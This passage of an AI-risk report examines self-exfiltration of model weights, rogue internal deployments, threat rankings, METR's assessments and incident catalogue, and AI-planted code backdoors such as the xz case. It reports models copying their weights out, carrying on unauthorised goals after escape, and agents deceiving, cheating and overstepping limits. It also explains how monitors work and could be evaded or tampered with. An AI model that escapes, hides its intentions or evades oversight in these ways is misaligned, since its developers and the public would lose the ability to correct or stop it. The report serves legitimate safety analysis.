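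A model that copies itself to outside computers has to take many bad actions to survive there, which would normally make training more useful. But the developer can't grade the escaped copy's work or update its weights, so any training has to happen before the escape, in simulated situations. Such training might make a model less inclined to leave, or more inclined to report itself if it found that it was running somewhere it shouldn't be. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 suggest that the model was not inclined to report itself.

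### How Opus 4 behaved in tests

Anthropic used an automated agent to test Opus 4 in a range of invented situations. Opus 4 tried to copy its weights to outside computers only in unusual cases, where many turns of conversation had led it to believe that leaving was the ethical choice. It never tried this on its own initiative, even in staged environments where an escape looked very likely to succeed.

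Anthropic was not certain that this would hold in every case. Opus 4 had a limited preference for its own survival, which might matter if the model learned that Anthropic was about to withdraw it. Anthropic had also tested whether the model would resort to blackmail in various scenarios. The model did not try to escape in any of them, but Anthropic still found its behaviour concerning.

The results were very different in tests that began after an escape, with Opus 4 running on an outside server under an altered system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work). Opus 4 was very likely to carry on with whatever goals the prompt contained. It did not appear to treat unauthorised operation as a problem, and it seemed unlikely to delete itself or tell anyone. A model's reluctance to escape therefore offers little protection if another party, such as a thief or a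 different model, copies the weights. Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that an escaped Opus 4 would pursue goals that led directly to catastrophe.

Other experiments have produced far more escape attempts. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The gap suggests that how often a model tries to escape depends heavily on the information it has been given about its situation, so a developer would need to test many situations to estimate the rate.

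Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) caution in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test will not necessarily do so in real use. Good behaviour in a test may not carry over either. Evidence from outside such tests was mildly reassuring as of late 2025. The UK's AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

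### Anthropic's case for low risk, and how it weakened

In October 2025, Anthropic rated self-exfiltration as low in frequency and high in complexity. The frequency rating reflects only the first stage, getting the weights out, when the company can most easily intervene. The complexity rating also reflects the second stage, in which the model has to stay in operation. Getting the weights out unnoticed would take considerable planning and knowledge of Anthropic's systems, and staying in operation would take sustained work near or beyond the limits of what Opus 4 could do.

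Anthropic gave several reasons for expecting to detect an attempt:

- The model would probably have to plan the escape in its reasoning text, the working notes that it writes before acting, where monitors could read the plan.
- It would probably fail visibly much more often than it succeeded.
- The agents with the most powerful access tended to work alongside a person, who could read the reasoning live and step in.

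The company also thought it "unlikely, though not impossible" that an Opus 4 agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get the weights out without anyone stopping it.

All of this depended on the model's weaknesses, and the next models had fewer of them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview seemed better than earlier models at keeping its intentions out of its reasoning text. Anthropic had earlier predicted that failures would far outnumber successes, but now it said only that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". It also now considered both monitoring and the security of the weights to be only weak reassurances.

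Anthropic had designed that security to stop most criminals and unsophisticated insiders. The company did not claim that it would stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines by their access to the systems that process the weights. Mythos Preview occasionally receives relatively sensitive access inside the company, so it could at times resemble a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic thought recklessness was the most likely cause of an escape by Mythos Preview. The model might copy itself to an outside computer as an extreme way around some obstacle in a long task, and it probably wouldn't try to hide this. An open attempt is easier to catch, but if it succeeds, the developer still can't recall the copy.

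The problem extends beyond one company. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Any argument that depends on reading a model's plans will probably need to be re-examined for each new model.

### Measurements of self-replication

Researchers have mostly measured the second stage. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills an AI would need to replicate itself, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 tests. AISI reported that by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

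These figures come from controlled environments, and the tasks are simpler than their real equivalents. AISI said when it introduced RepliBench that it simulates services such as payment processors where possible and tests the component skills separately. A low score is good evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but a model with a high score may still be unable to. For example, if replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

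The models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power. They were worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, but the models it tested are now more than a year old.

Air and colleagues, most of whom work at Palisade Research, tested a longer sequence in one piece. Each model had to break into a server that the researchers had made deliberately easy to attack, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. Leaving out runs in which the model refused, the success rates rose steeply within a year:

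| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, a publicly available model, because they had no access to their own. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether Opus 4.6 could get its weights out of Anthropic. A smaller Qwen model copied its own weights in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This model can run on a single chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent.

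Such copies could multiply if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before someone shuts it down. In the last step of one chain of copies, about 6% of runs succeeded. At that rate, a copy needs around 17 attempts to produce one successor, which would take less than a day if each attempt takes an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so on these numbers the copies would multiply.

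However, this calculation assumes an unlimited supply of badly defended machines with suitable chips. Air and colleagues told the models which server to attack and left out the defences that real servers have. They think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the right hardware is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this step at scale.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes experiments, published by Anthropic in October 2026, on whether small models could spread through cheap, poorly secured household devices such as Android TV boxes. Models with under 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the steps but struggled to finish the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models finished it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic predicted that small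 models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, but expected them to spread slowly.

### Whether the stakes are still limited

In 2025, Anthropic judged the stakes of an escape to be low compared with most other pathways, even if the model kept itself running. It listed the model's limited ability to fund and run itself as a separate reassurance. In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the claim about stakes almost word for word and again graded it a moderate reassurance. It no longer listed limited ability separately, though it still thought sustained operation was probably near or beyond the model's limits.

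By autumn, the company sounded much more concerned. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over "the entire internet" within a year or sooner, using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Amodei was talking about where AI might be heading, so he did not strictly contradict the assessment of Mythos Preview. But if he is even roughly right, a developer can't assume that a claim of limited stakes for one model also holds for the next.

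Sceptics quoted by Geo News doubt that the danger is close. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's October post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Others argue that models are too large to move efficiently and that enough computing power to run them would be hard to find. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the scenario is reasonable to study, but says that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

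Model size is the best reason to think that the stakes are still limited. Small models could spread most easily, but many are already public, so the escape of one more would add little risk. The models that could do the most harm need terabytes of storage and scarce hardware. These requirements offer less protection than they seem to, because a stolen frontier model needs only one well-equipped host to be dangerous, and a criminal group might be willing to provide it. Air and colleagues add that an escaped model could switch to a smaller model or a way of running that needs fewer resources. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so developers cannot assume that real companies are out of reach.

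Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI tracked it as a condition for releasing models. Both have since dropped those rules, according to Air and colleagues. The companies now have fewer formal rules that would make them reassess the risks if models became much better at replicating.

Anthropic also claimed in both 2025 and 2026 that the benefit of catching a model in the act arguably outweighs the damage if it gets away. A failed escape would reveal a misaligned model before it did anything worse. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the company is to catch an attempt. If it catches 95% of attempts, they are harmful on average only if an escape does more than 19 times as much harm as a catch does good. If it catches 60%, the threshold is only 1.5 times. Anthropic did not publish its odds of catching an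 attempt, but its confidence in detection had fallen while the skills a copy would need on outside computers were improving quickly.

The comparative claim could still be true, because the other pathways have also become more dangerous, and an AI running unmonitored inside the company might do more harm than one that left. But the claim is a much less convincing reason to tolerate weak controls on the weights than it was in 2025. A developer that is wrong about the stakes can't retrieve a copy that has already left, even if it tightens its controls for the next model.

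## Running unmonitored inside the company

An AI that runs without safeguards on its developer's own computers is easier to stop than an escaped copy, because the developer knows where the machines are and can turn them off. But an unmonitored run inside the company may be easier to start and could do more damage while it lasts.

The concept of a rogue deployment comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. A developer normally applies safety measures, such as monitoring, to every use of its model, including use by its own staff. A rogue deployment is any instance of the model running without these measures. It is internal if it runs on the developer's own machines and external if it runs on machines the developer doesn't control. The definition doesn't depend on who removed the safeguards. An employee who skips a safety step out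 of laziness creates a rogue deployment, and so do hackers who break in, fail to steal the weights and run the model on the developer's machines instead.

### Why starting one may take so few actions

Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" only for an outcome the developer can't accept even once, such as an AI starting a war or amassing great power. An AI could cause a catastrophe with every safeguard in place, if the safeguards fail to reveal the danger in time. Or it could first set up a rogue deployment and then work towards the catastrophe without safeguards.

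To cause a catastrophe, an AI would need to take either a few actions far beyond human ability or a large number of more ordinary ones. Shlegeris expects the first AIs able to transform society won't be wildly more intelligent than people, so they would need to take many actions, each giving the safeguards another chance to catch them. Starting a rogue deployment could be much simpler. If an agent has direct access to the weights and suitable chips, about twenty lines of simple code might be enough.

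Suppose a plan takes 500 bad actions and the developer has a 1% chance of catching each one. If the AI takes all 500 under monitoring, the developer has a 99% chance of catching at least one. If the AI needs five monitored actions to start a rogue deployment and takes the other 495 unmonitored inside it, the chance falls to 5%.

Shlegeris wrote that internal deployments are a serious problem if AIs do a lot of research with direct access to the weights. Otherwise, he wrote, whether they are a serious problem depends on what kind of access the AIs' work requires. Withholding the weights would not remove the threat entirely, because an agent might instead get a privileged connection to the company's model service. He also acknowledged that some catastrophes may take only a few actions, even under monitoring. The most convincing example he had heard was an AI sabotaging the alignment of its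 successors, perhaps by poisoning their training data.

A developer has to show both that the AI can't directly cause a catastrophe while the safeguards are working and that no rogue deployment can begin during that time. According to Shlegeris, people often leave the second task to security staff. He thinks safety staff should consider it their problem too, since a misaligned model that writes software inside the company would quite likely try to start a rogue deployment.

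### The launch and the continued operation

As with self-exfiltration, the ratings change once the first stage is over.

| | Launch | Continued operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of actions** | Few | Many, over days to months |
| **Detection latency** | Up to about a day if monitors recognise the attempt in the overnight logs | Hours to months, depending mostly on size |
| **Reversibility** | Nearly complete if staff stop the deployment before it does anything | Staff can stop the deployment, but may not be able to undo its work |

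The launch is a concentrated threat, and the developer needs blocking review or strict limits on access to prevent it. While the AI keeps running, staff have many more chances to notice something, but the usual monitors no longer cover its actions. Training can't do much at this stage either, largely for the same reasons as with an escaped copy.

Rogue deployments also vary widely in size. Shlegeris describes a small one that uses part of the computing time approved for an ordinary job, in his example 100 chip-hours (such as 100 chips running for one hour). In the largest, the AI has taken over most of a datacentre unnoticed. Even ten chips running for one hour could let a model take thousands of unmonitored actions, which it could use to look for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment. A company that finds a tiny deployment that has already ended therefore still has to check what it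 did.

### What switching off the datacentre can undo

A company can reliably shut down an internal deployment, though Shlegeris notes that this may be expensive. In the worst case, it can turn off or even destroy the whole datacentre. This would also stop training runs and customer services unrelated to the rogue AI, so executives would probably want strong evidence first.

Turning off the machines prevents further harm from that deployment, but the AI may already have changed code, altered experiment results, edited training data or copied the weights out. The company can reverse the first three if it finds out what the AI changed and still has a clean version, but nobody can reverse the copying of the weights.

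Suppose the company keeps backups for 30 days. If it discovers the unmonitored deployment 20 days after the launch, it can restore its systems from a backup made before the launch. After 45 days, every remaining backup dates from a time when the AI could have tampered with it, so staff would have to inspect the systems piece by piece or rebuild them. Staff also need to know when the deployment began, because a backup made one day after the launch might contain the program that started it.

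Some consequences of sabotage extend beyond the company's computers. A team may have abandoned a good line of research because of a falsified experiment, or the company may have released a model after a test that the rogue AI had altered. Correcting the results would not recover the months the team lost or undo the release.

The company can end the deployment at any time, but the damage gets harder to repair the longer the deployment runs. Anthropic classified the threat as irreversible in August 2026, which is reasonable if "irreversible" describes the damage rather than the deployment.

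### What chip use and account activity can reveal

A running model needs chips, and AI companies rarely have any to spare. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic wrote that many of its people could notice unwanted chip use through their work and ask about it. A smaller number might notice heavy unexplained traffic over a privileged connection to the model service.

Account activity can also reveal an unmonitored agent. An agent usually works with the permissions of the employee who started it, and Anthropic believed that ordinary security practices would make it very difficult for a program to run for long without that employee routinely seeing it. For example, an engineer who left an agent working on Friday might find an unfamiliar job under her name on Monday. But if she runs dozens of agents, she might assume that one of them started the job for a good reason. Detection latency would then keep growing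 after she saw the job, because she hadn't recognized it as a threat.

These clues reveal large deployments much better than small ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each costing £2 an hour to run. Running ten chips for an hour costs £20 and uses about 0.004% of that day's computing. A deployment on a quarter of the chips uses £120,000 of computing a day and would delay other people's jobs.

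A longer deployment also helps the company, provided that it has some chance of noticing the deployment each day. If that chance were 5%, about half of all deployments would go unnoticed for two weeks, 21% for 30 days and only 1% for 90 days. At 90 days, 40% would still be unnoticed if the daily chance were 1%.

The daily chance of being caught is unlikely to stay the same. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that an agent that runs for a long time has to get past future safeguards as well as current ones, and that each attempt increases its risk of being caught. The company also doubted that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly for several months. But an AI that tampered with the monitoring system could reduce the daily chance. Safeguards added a month later would be of little use against such tampering or against copying the weights out of the company,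 both of which Anthropic named as examples of the fast attacks that make up the main remaining risk.

### Anthropic's ratings

In its pilot, Anthropic rated this pathway moderate in frequency and high in complexity because of two difficulties. The AI would first have to get its safeguards reduced, and would then need a consistent effort to do anything meaningful without giving itself away. The frequency rating therefore covers both stages, and the first stage alone would presumably have been rated "low".

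Anthropic considered three kinds of monitoring and found each only weakly reassuring:

- **Before the launch:** A model looking for an opportunity would very likely discuss its intentions in its reasoning text, but Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that a user or an automated monitor would catch this.
- **After the launch:** The program would tend to become visible to the user whose permissions the model had used.
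- **Across the company:** Staff might notice missing chips or odd traffic in the course of other work.

The last two depend heavily on employees noticing and following up on something odd, which probably explains some of the low grade. In the same report, Anthropic rated monitoring for self-exfiltration as strong. An escaping model has to send a very large file past the company's limits on outgoing data, but an internal deployment doesn't have to send anything out.

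The pilot's main reassurance was that Opus 4 was not good enough at complex work on internal systems to launch a rogue deployment or achieve much with one. In April 2026, Anthropic no longer listed this as a separate reassurance for Mythos Preview. It also downgraded the model's lack of inclination to a weak reassurance, partly because a model might launch a rogue deployment for mundane reasons, such as getting around a missing permission or a rate limit (a cap on how often a program can use a service).

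Anthropic partly made up for this with a new moderate reassurance that it had no evidence a rogue deployment would go on to do anything harmful, even if Mythos Preview created one as a side effect of some task. It also thought monitoring was somewhat likely to catch at least one attempt, successful or not, before an AI used a lasting deployment to carry out another threat. But it warned that even one successful launch could have serious consequences, so catching the second attempt might be too late.

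thezvi, commenting on the August report, accepts that Anthropic would probably detect a deployment as extensive as its definition requires. The catch, which he calls obvious, is that the claim covers only deployments that fit the definition.

### How duration changes the category

Anthropic counts any rogue deployment shorter than a few days as targeted sabotage of safety research. Catching a deployment early therefore moves it to a category with low frequency instead of moderate, and with monitoring rated moderate instead of weak. Two deployments could begin with the same actions but belong in different categories because staff found one within a day and the other after three weeks.

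An AI that runs unmonitored only briefly has little time to build anything, so it may do the most harm by damaging a few important experiments. But nobody knows at launch how long an unmonitored deployment will last, so the company needs the same safeguards against short and long ones.

The rule also fits some short deployments badly. In the earlier example, an AI could copy out a large model's weights in 44 hours. The deployment would count as brief, but its main result would be permanent. Here it would be more useful to classify deployments by what the AI could access than by how long they last.

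### Greenblatt's ranking of threats

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, ranked the threats from misaligned AI in *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, which Redwood Research published in 2025. He first sorted them into three overlapping clusters.

- **Breaking internal security rules:** This cluster includes both kinds of rogue deployment. It also covers cases where only some safeguards are missing, where an agent gains permissions it shouldn't have, or where it interferes with experiments outside its job.
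- **Sabotaging important work:** The AI follows the security rules but does its work badly or dishonestly, for example in safety research or in training the next model.
- **Causing harm through side effects:** The AI's assigned work may be fine, but it manipulates the people around it, say, or attacks other organisations.

Greenblatt's order of priorities, from highest to lowest, was roughly as follows:

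1. Prevent or catch rogue internal deployments.
2. Get useful, unsabotaged work from AIs, beginning with safety research that is easy to check.
3. Prevent or catch other security failures, including self-exfiltration.
4. Prevent substantial manipulation of people.
5. Make it harder for AIs to sandbag on tests of their abilities or to manipulate experiments on themselves.
6. Get useful, unsabotaged work on tasks that are much harder to check, such as strategic advice.
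7. Prevent very large side effects, such as terrorism, by AIs that are not in a rogue deployment.

The last item is low on the list partly because Greenblatt thinks it may be very easy to prevent. The order therefore reflects how much effort a developer should put into preventing each threat, not only how bad the threat would be.

### Why he puts internal deployment above escape

Greenblatt is thinking mainly of the most severe version, in which an AI secretly uses a large share of the company's chips, perhaps 25%, and can alter any program in the company's datacentre. Such an AI would effectively control the company's core operations. It could research weapons or cyberattacks, or develop better AI, with nobody watching. It could also sabotage the company's alignment research and tamper with the safety training of any model on the same machines.

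An escaped copy would probably have far less computing power, so other organisations with equally good models could outpace it. It would also lose its access to the developer's systems. Similarly, an employee who secretly takes over a bank's computer system can do more damage from inside the bank than after running off with a copy of the software.

The ranking depends on how long a developer is willing to pause AI development to reduce the risk. For his main list, Greenblatt assumes the developer would pause for about six months.

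| Willingness to pause | Highest priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | Useful work | Internal deployment | Self-exfiltration |
| About six months | Internal deployment | Useful work | Self-exfiltration |
| More than five years | Internal deployment | Self-exfiltration | Useful work |

If there is little willingness to pause, preventing internal deployments may be infeasible, so a developer might do better to get as much useful safety work from its AIs as it can. An escape also matters less if nobody was going to pause. If a long pause is likely, an escaped copy becomes more dangerous, because it could keep developing AI or gaining power while the careful developers wait. Greenblatt would then "potentially" rank self-exfiltration second, though he never ranks it above internal deployment.

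### Reasons to doubt the ranking

The strong version of the threat may not be possible yet. Greenblatt calls its viability "quite unclear" and would like security experts to study it. He finds it most plausible once AIs do most AI research on their own, because staff would then know much less about what each chip is for. AIs could also work fast and coordinate well enough to stay ahead of people checking for inconsistencies. Until then, staff would probably notice if a quarter of the chips were unaccounted for.

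Smaller deployments are more realistic, but the argument for ranking them above an escape is much weaker. An AI that secretly uses ten chips doesn't control the company, and staff can stop it for good if they find it before it spreads. An escaped copy might start with as little computing power, but its developer can't turn it off.

Greenblatt also describes several ways an escaped copy could become very dangerous. If attacking turns out to be much easier than defending, a capable copy could do enormous harm with limited resources. It could also ally itself with a government that has plenty of chips but couldn't steal the model on its own. But an escape adds less danger if many people already have the model because it is public or has been stolen.

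An AI running unmonitored inside the company could use that position to copy out the weights, so preventing unmonitored internal deployments would also block one route to escape. This is a good reason to give them priority even if an escape would be worse. Shlegeris reached a similar view, but mostly because he was optimistic about simple measures against copying the weights. In a later note on his essay, he still thought internal deployments were probably the more important threat for a company that uses possibly misaligned agents.

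The ranking seems right for a company whose agents have broad access and do much of its research. It is less convincing for a company whose agents work through a narrow service and never access the weights, particularly if its limits on outgoing data are loose.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether current agents could do this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered the four weeks to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning text, along with private information on how it used and monitored AI.

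METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Shlegeris's definition is slightly different because it depends on missing safeguards. Agents that staff knowingly run without monitoring would meet only Shlegeris's definition. The difference could matter in practice because, according to thezvi, a section of Anthropic's August 2026 report concerns unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

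METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust, meaning able to survive the company's efforts to find and stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both findings are about a company that already suspects something, so they don't establish how long a small deployment could run before anyone became suspicious.

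**Means.** AI agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An AI could launch an unmonitored deployment with little skill in these areas, but it would need that skill to keep the deployment hidden.

When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment was therefore the same kind of recklessness that worried Anthropic.

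The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do that sort of planning in their reasoning text, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to evade monitoring this way. That conclusion holds only while models need to reason in readable text and monitors read it.

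The companies couldn't veto the published report, which made it more independent than METR's earlier work with them. But any participant could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company started the process and left. Participants could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

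METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after its first assessment, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. The first one ended four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its reassuring findings may already be out of date.

### The catalogue of agent incidents

The June 2026 version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against the user's intention.

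| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR used an AI agent to search public documents and included every individual incident with enough detail. It believes most of the public incidents happened in real use. It left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose the most interesting cases after a quick review.

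METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier. This is a slight weakness, since at least 21 of the 44 incidents came from reports on Anthropic's own models, including seven from the report on Opus 4.7 itself.

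Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR marked some incidents as approaching the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment. Keeping such a deployment running through a high-priority shutdown effort appeared well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence in its logs. METR therefore concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if companies applied it. This is encouraging for companies that monitor all their agents, but offers little reassurance where coverage has gaps. It also doesn't establish how quickly monitoring would catch an incident, and an overnight check could detect a deployment many hours after it began.

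The catalogue doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because METR selected the cases and doesn't know how many tasks went normally. Anthropic's large share of the cases doesn't show that its agents behave worse than others, since the company may publish more. The catalogue also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, so it's not surprising that all 44 left evidence a monitor could have found. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

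## Inserting vulnerabilities in code

A rogue deployment uses chips for as long as it runs, but a vulnerability can sit unused in a company's code for years. An AI that writes much of its developer's software might need only one change to plant a backdoor, a deliberate vulnerability that an intruder can use later.

### Writing, release and exploitation

The harm from a planted flaw depends on when the model writes it, when the company deploys the code, and when an intruder exploits it.

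| | Before release | After release | After exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people must undo** | One change to the code | The same change on every machine that runs the code | Whatever the intruder did, as well as the flaw |
| **Reversibility** | Complete and cheap | Complete, but slower and more expensive | Partial, because nobody can recall copied data or weights |

The response window closes when someone exploits the vulnerability, and the company can't know when that will be. In Anthropic's version of the threat, a later misaligned model exploits it, so months or years may pass first. But an ordinary hacker could find the same flaw within a week. The sabotage takes few actions, and the response window is probably long but unpredictable.

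*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack et al., 2022) divides a vulnerability's life into four phases. The first lasts until someone discovers the flaw, the second until it is published, the third until there is a fix, and the fourth until every affected machine has the fix. An accidental flaw is fairly safe during the first phase, because nobody knows about it. A planted flaw skips that phase, because whoever planted it knows about it from the start.

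Finding a vulnerability takes far longer than fixing it. According to GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a vulnerability in open-source software typically goes undetected for 218 weeks. The community then typically needs 4.4 weeks to release a fix and another 10 to alert users. Projects that apply the fix typically do so within a week. The 218-week figure is probably too high, because GitHub often had to count from the oldest version that might contain the vulnerability, but detection would still take most of the time if the true figure were half that.

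Some harmful code changes do damage without anyone having to exploit them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes two accidents of this kind. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A saboteur could cause similar damage with one accepted change, leaving only minutes to respond, whereas a backdoor usually leaves more time.

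### The xz Utils backdoor

A person or group, not an AI, inserted the best-documented backdoor of recent years into xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin was maintaining the tools as an unpaid hobby when a contributor using the name "Jia Tan" began to help. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
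| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts, probably fake, press Collin to share control |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan is by now able to change the code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor |
| 4 March 2024 | Red Hat's versions of Linux begin to show errors that come from the backdoor |
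| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.1, also with a backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | The developer Andres Freund privately warns Debian, which publishes a version of Linux |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public |

The XZ backdoor let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Freund found it by accident while measuring the speed of some software. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a lot of processor time (Alden, 2024, *How the XZ backdoor works*) and traced the cause.

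Detection latency was 33 days from the first backdoored release. Errors appeared on Red Hat's systems after nine days, but for more than three weeks nobody recognised them as signs of an attack. If Freund had been working on something else that month, the latency could have been much longer.

Removing the backdoor was quick where people could return to an older version, as Debian did on the day of Freund's private warning. But many systems had distributed the backdoored release, including Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Debian also shut down and rebuilt the machines that build its software, apparently in case the backdoor had affected them too.

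In *XZ Utils backdoor*, Collin (2024) could identify the suspect releases because Jia Tan had signed them, while Collin had signed his own. An AI developer could narrow its search the same way if it recorded which agent wrote each change. The timeline mentions no use of the backdoor before its discovery. An intrusion would have made the cleanup much harder, because each affected machine's owner would have had to find out what the intruder had taken or changed.

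Jia Tan spent 14 months earning direct access to the code and released the backdoor 14 months after that. An AI agent often gets access to its developer's code with its first task, so it could skip most of that work. But Jia Tan could publish a release alone, whereas a company can require someone else to approve whatever its agents write.

### How long ordinary vulnerabilities last

One case is a poor guide to detection latency. Accidental vulnerabilities are a better baseline because there are thousands of them. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 5,914 of them in 11 large open-source projects and measured the time from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years.

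The figure varies with the software and the method. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) covers three encryption libraries, and *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) compares several collections of software packages. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues followed 3,663 vulnerabilities across 1,096 projects in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed about 125,000 bugs in the kernel, or core, of Linux, most of which were not known security flaws.

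| Study | Flaws studied | Time in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in all 11 projects | Mean 1,501 days; median 1,078 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Chromium, the basis of Google's browser | Mean 758 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library | Mean 2,602 days |
| *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* | Vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries | Median 1,527 days |
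| *Open Source, Open Threats?* | Vulnerabilities in software packages | Means from 847 to 1,473 days |
| Iannone and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects | Median at least 511 days |
| Qu | Linux kernel bugs of all kinds | Mean 2.1 years; median 0.7 years |

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, at least up to about 5,000 days. The share of flaws still in the code after t days is then roughly

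e^(−t/1501)

Under this formula, people fix only 2% of vulnerabilities within 33 days, the time it took to find the xz backdoor. They fix 22% within a year and 70% within five years. Because an exponential distribution is memoryless, a flaw that has survived for five years has the same 22% chance of being fixed in the next year as a new one. A company therefore can't assume that old code is safe just because nobody has found a flaw in it.

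All these studies count only flaws that somebody eventually found, so true lifetimes are probably longer. Planted flaws may last longer than accidental ones because whoever plants them will try to make them hard to notice, or they may be found sooner because a working backdoor can have side effects, such as the slow logins that Freund noticed.

People may be finding bugs faster. Qu reports that people found 69% of the kernel bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, up from 31% of those introduced in 2014. This comparison overstates the gain, because it leaves out bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet. Alexopoulos and colleagues instead grouped vulnerabilities by the year they were fixed, and found that the average lifetime rose by about 43 days a year.

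### How often reviewers find flaws

Automated review can catch many ordinary bugs before release. Qu trained an AI tool on kernel changes up to 2023 and tested it on changes from 2024. The tool flagged 92.2% of the changes that introduced bugs and only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

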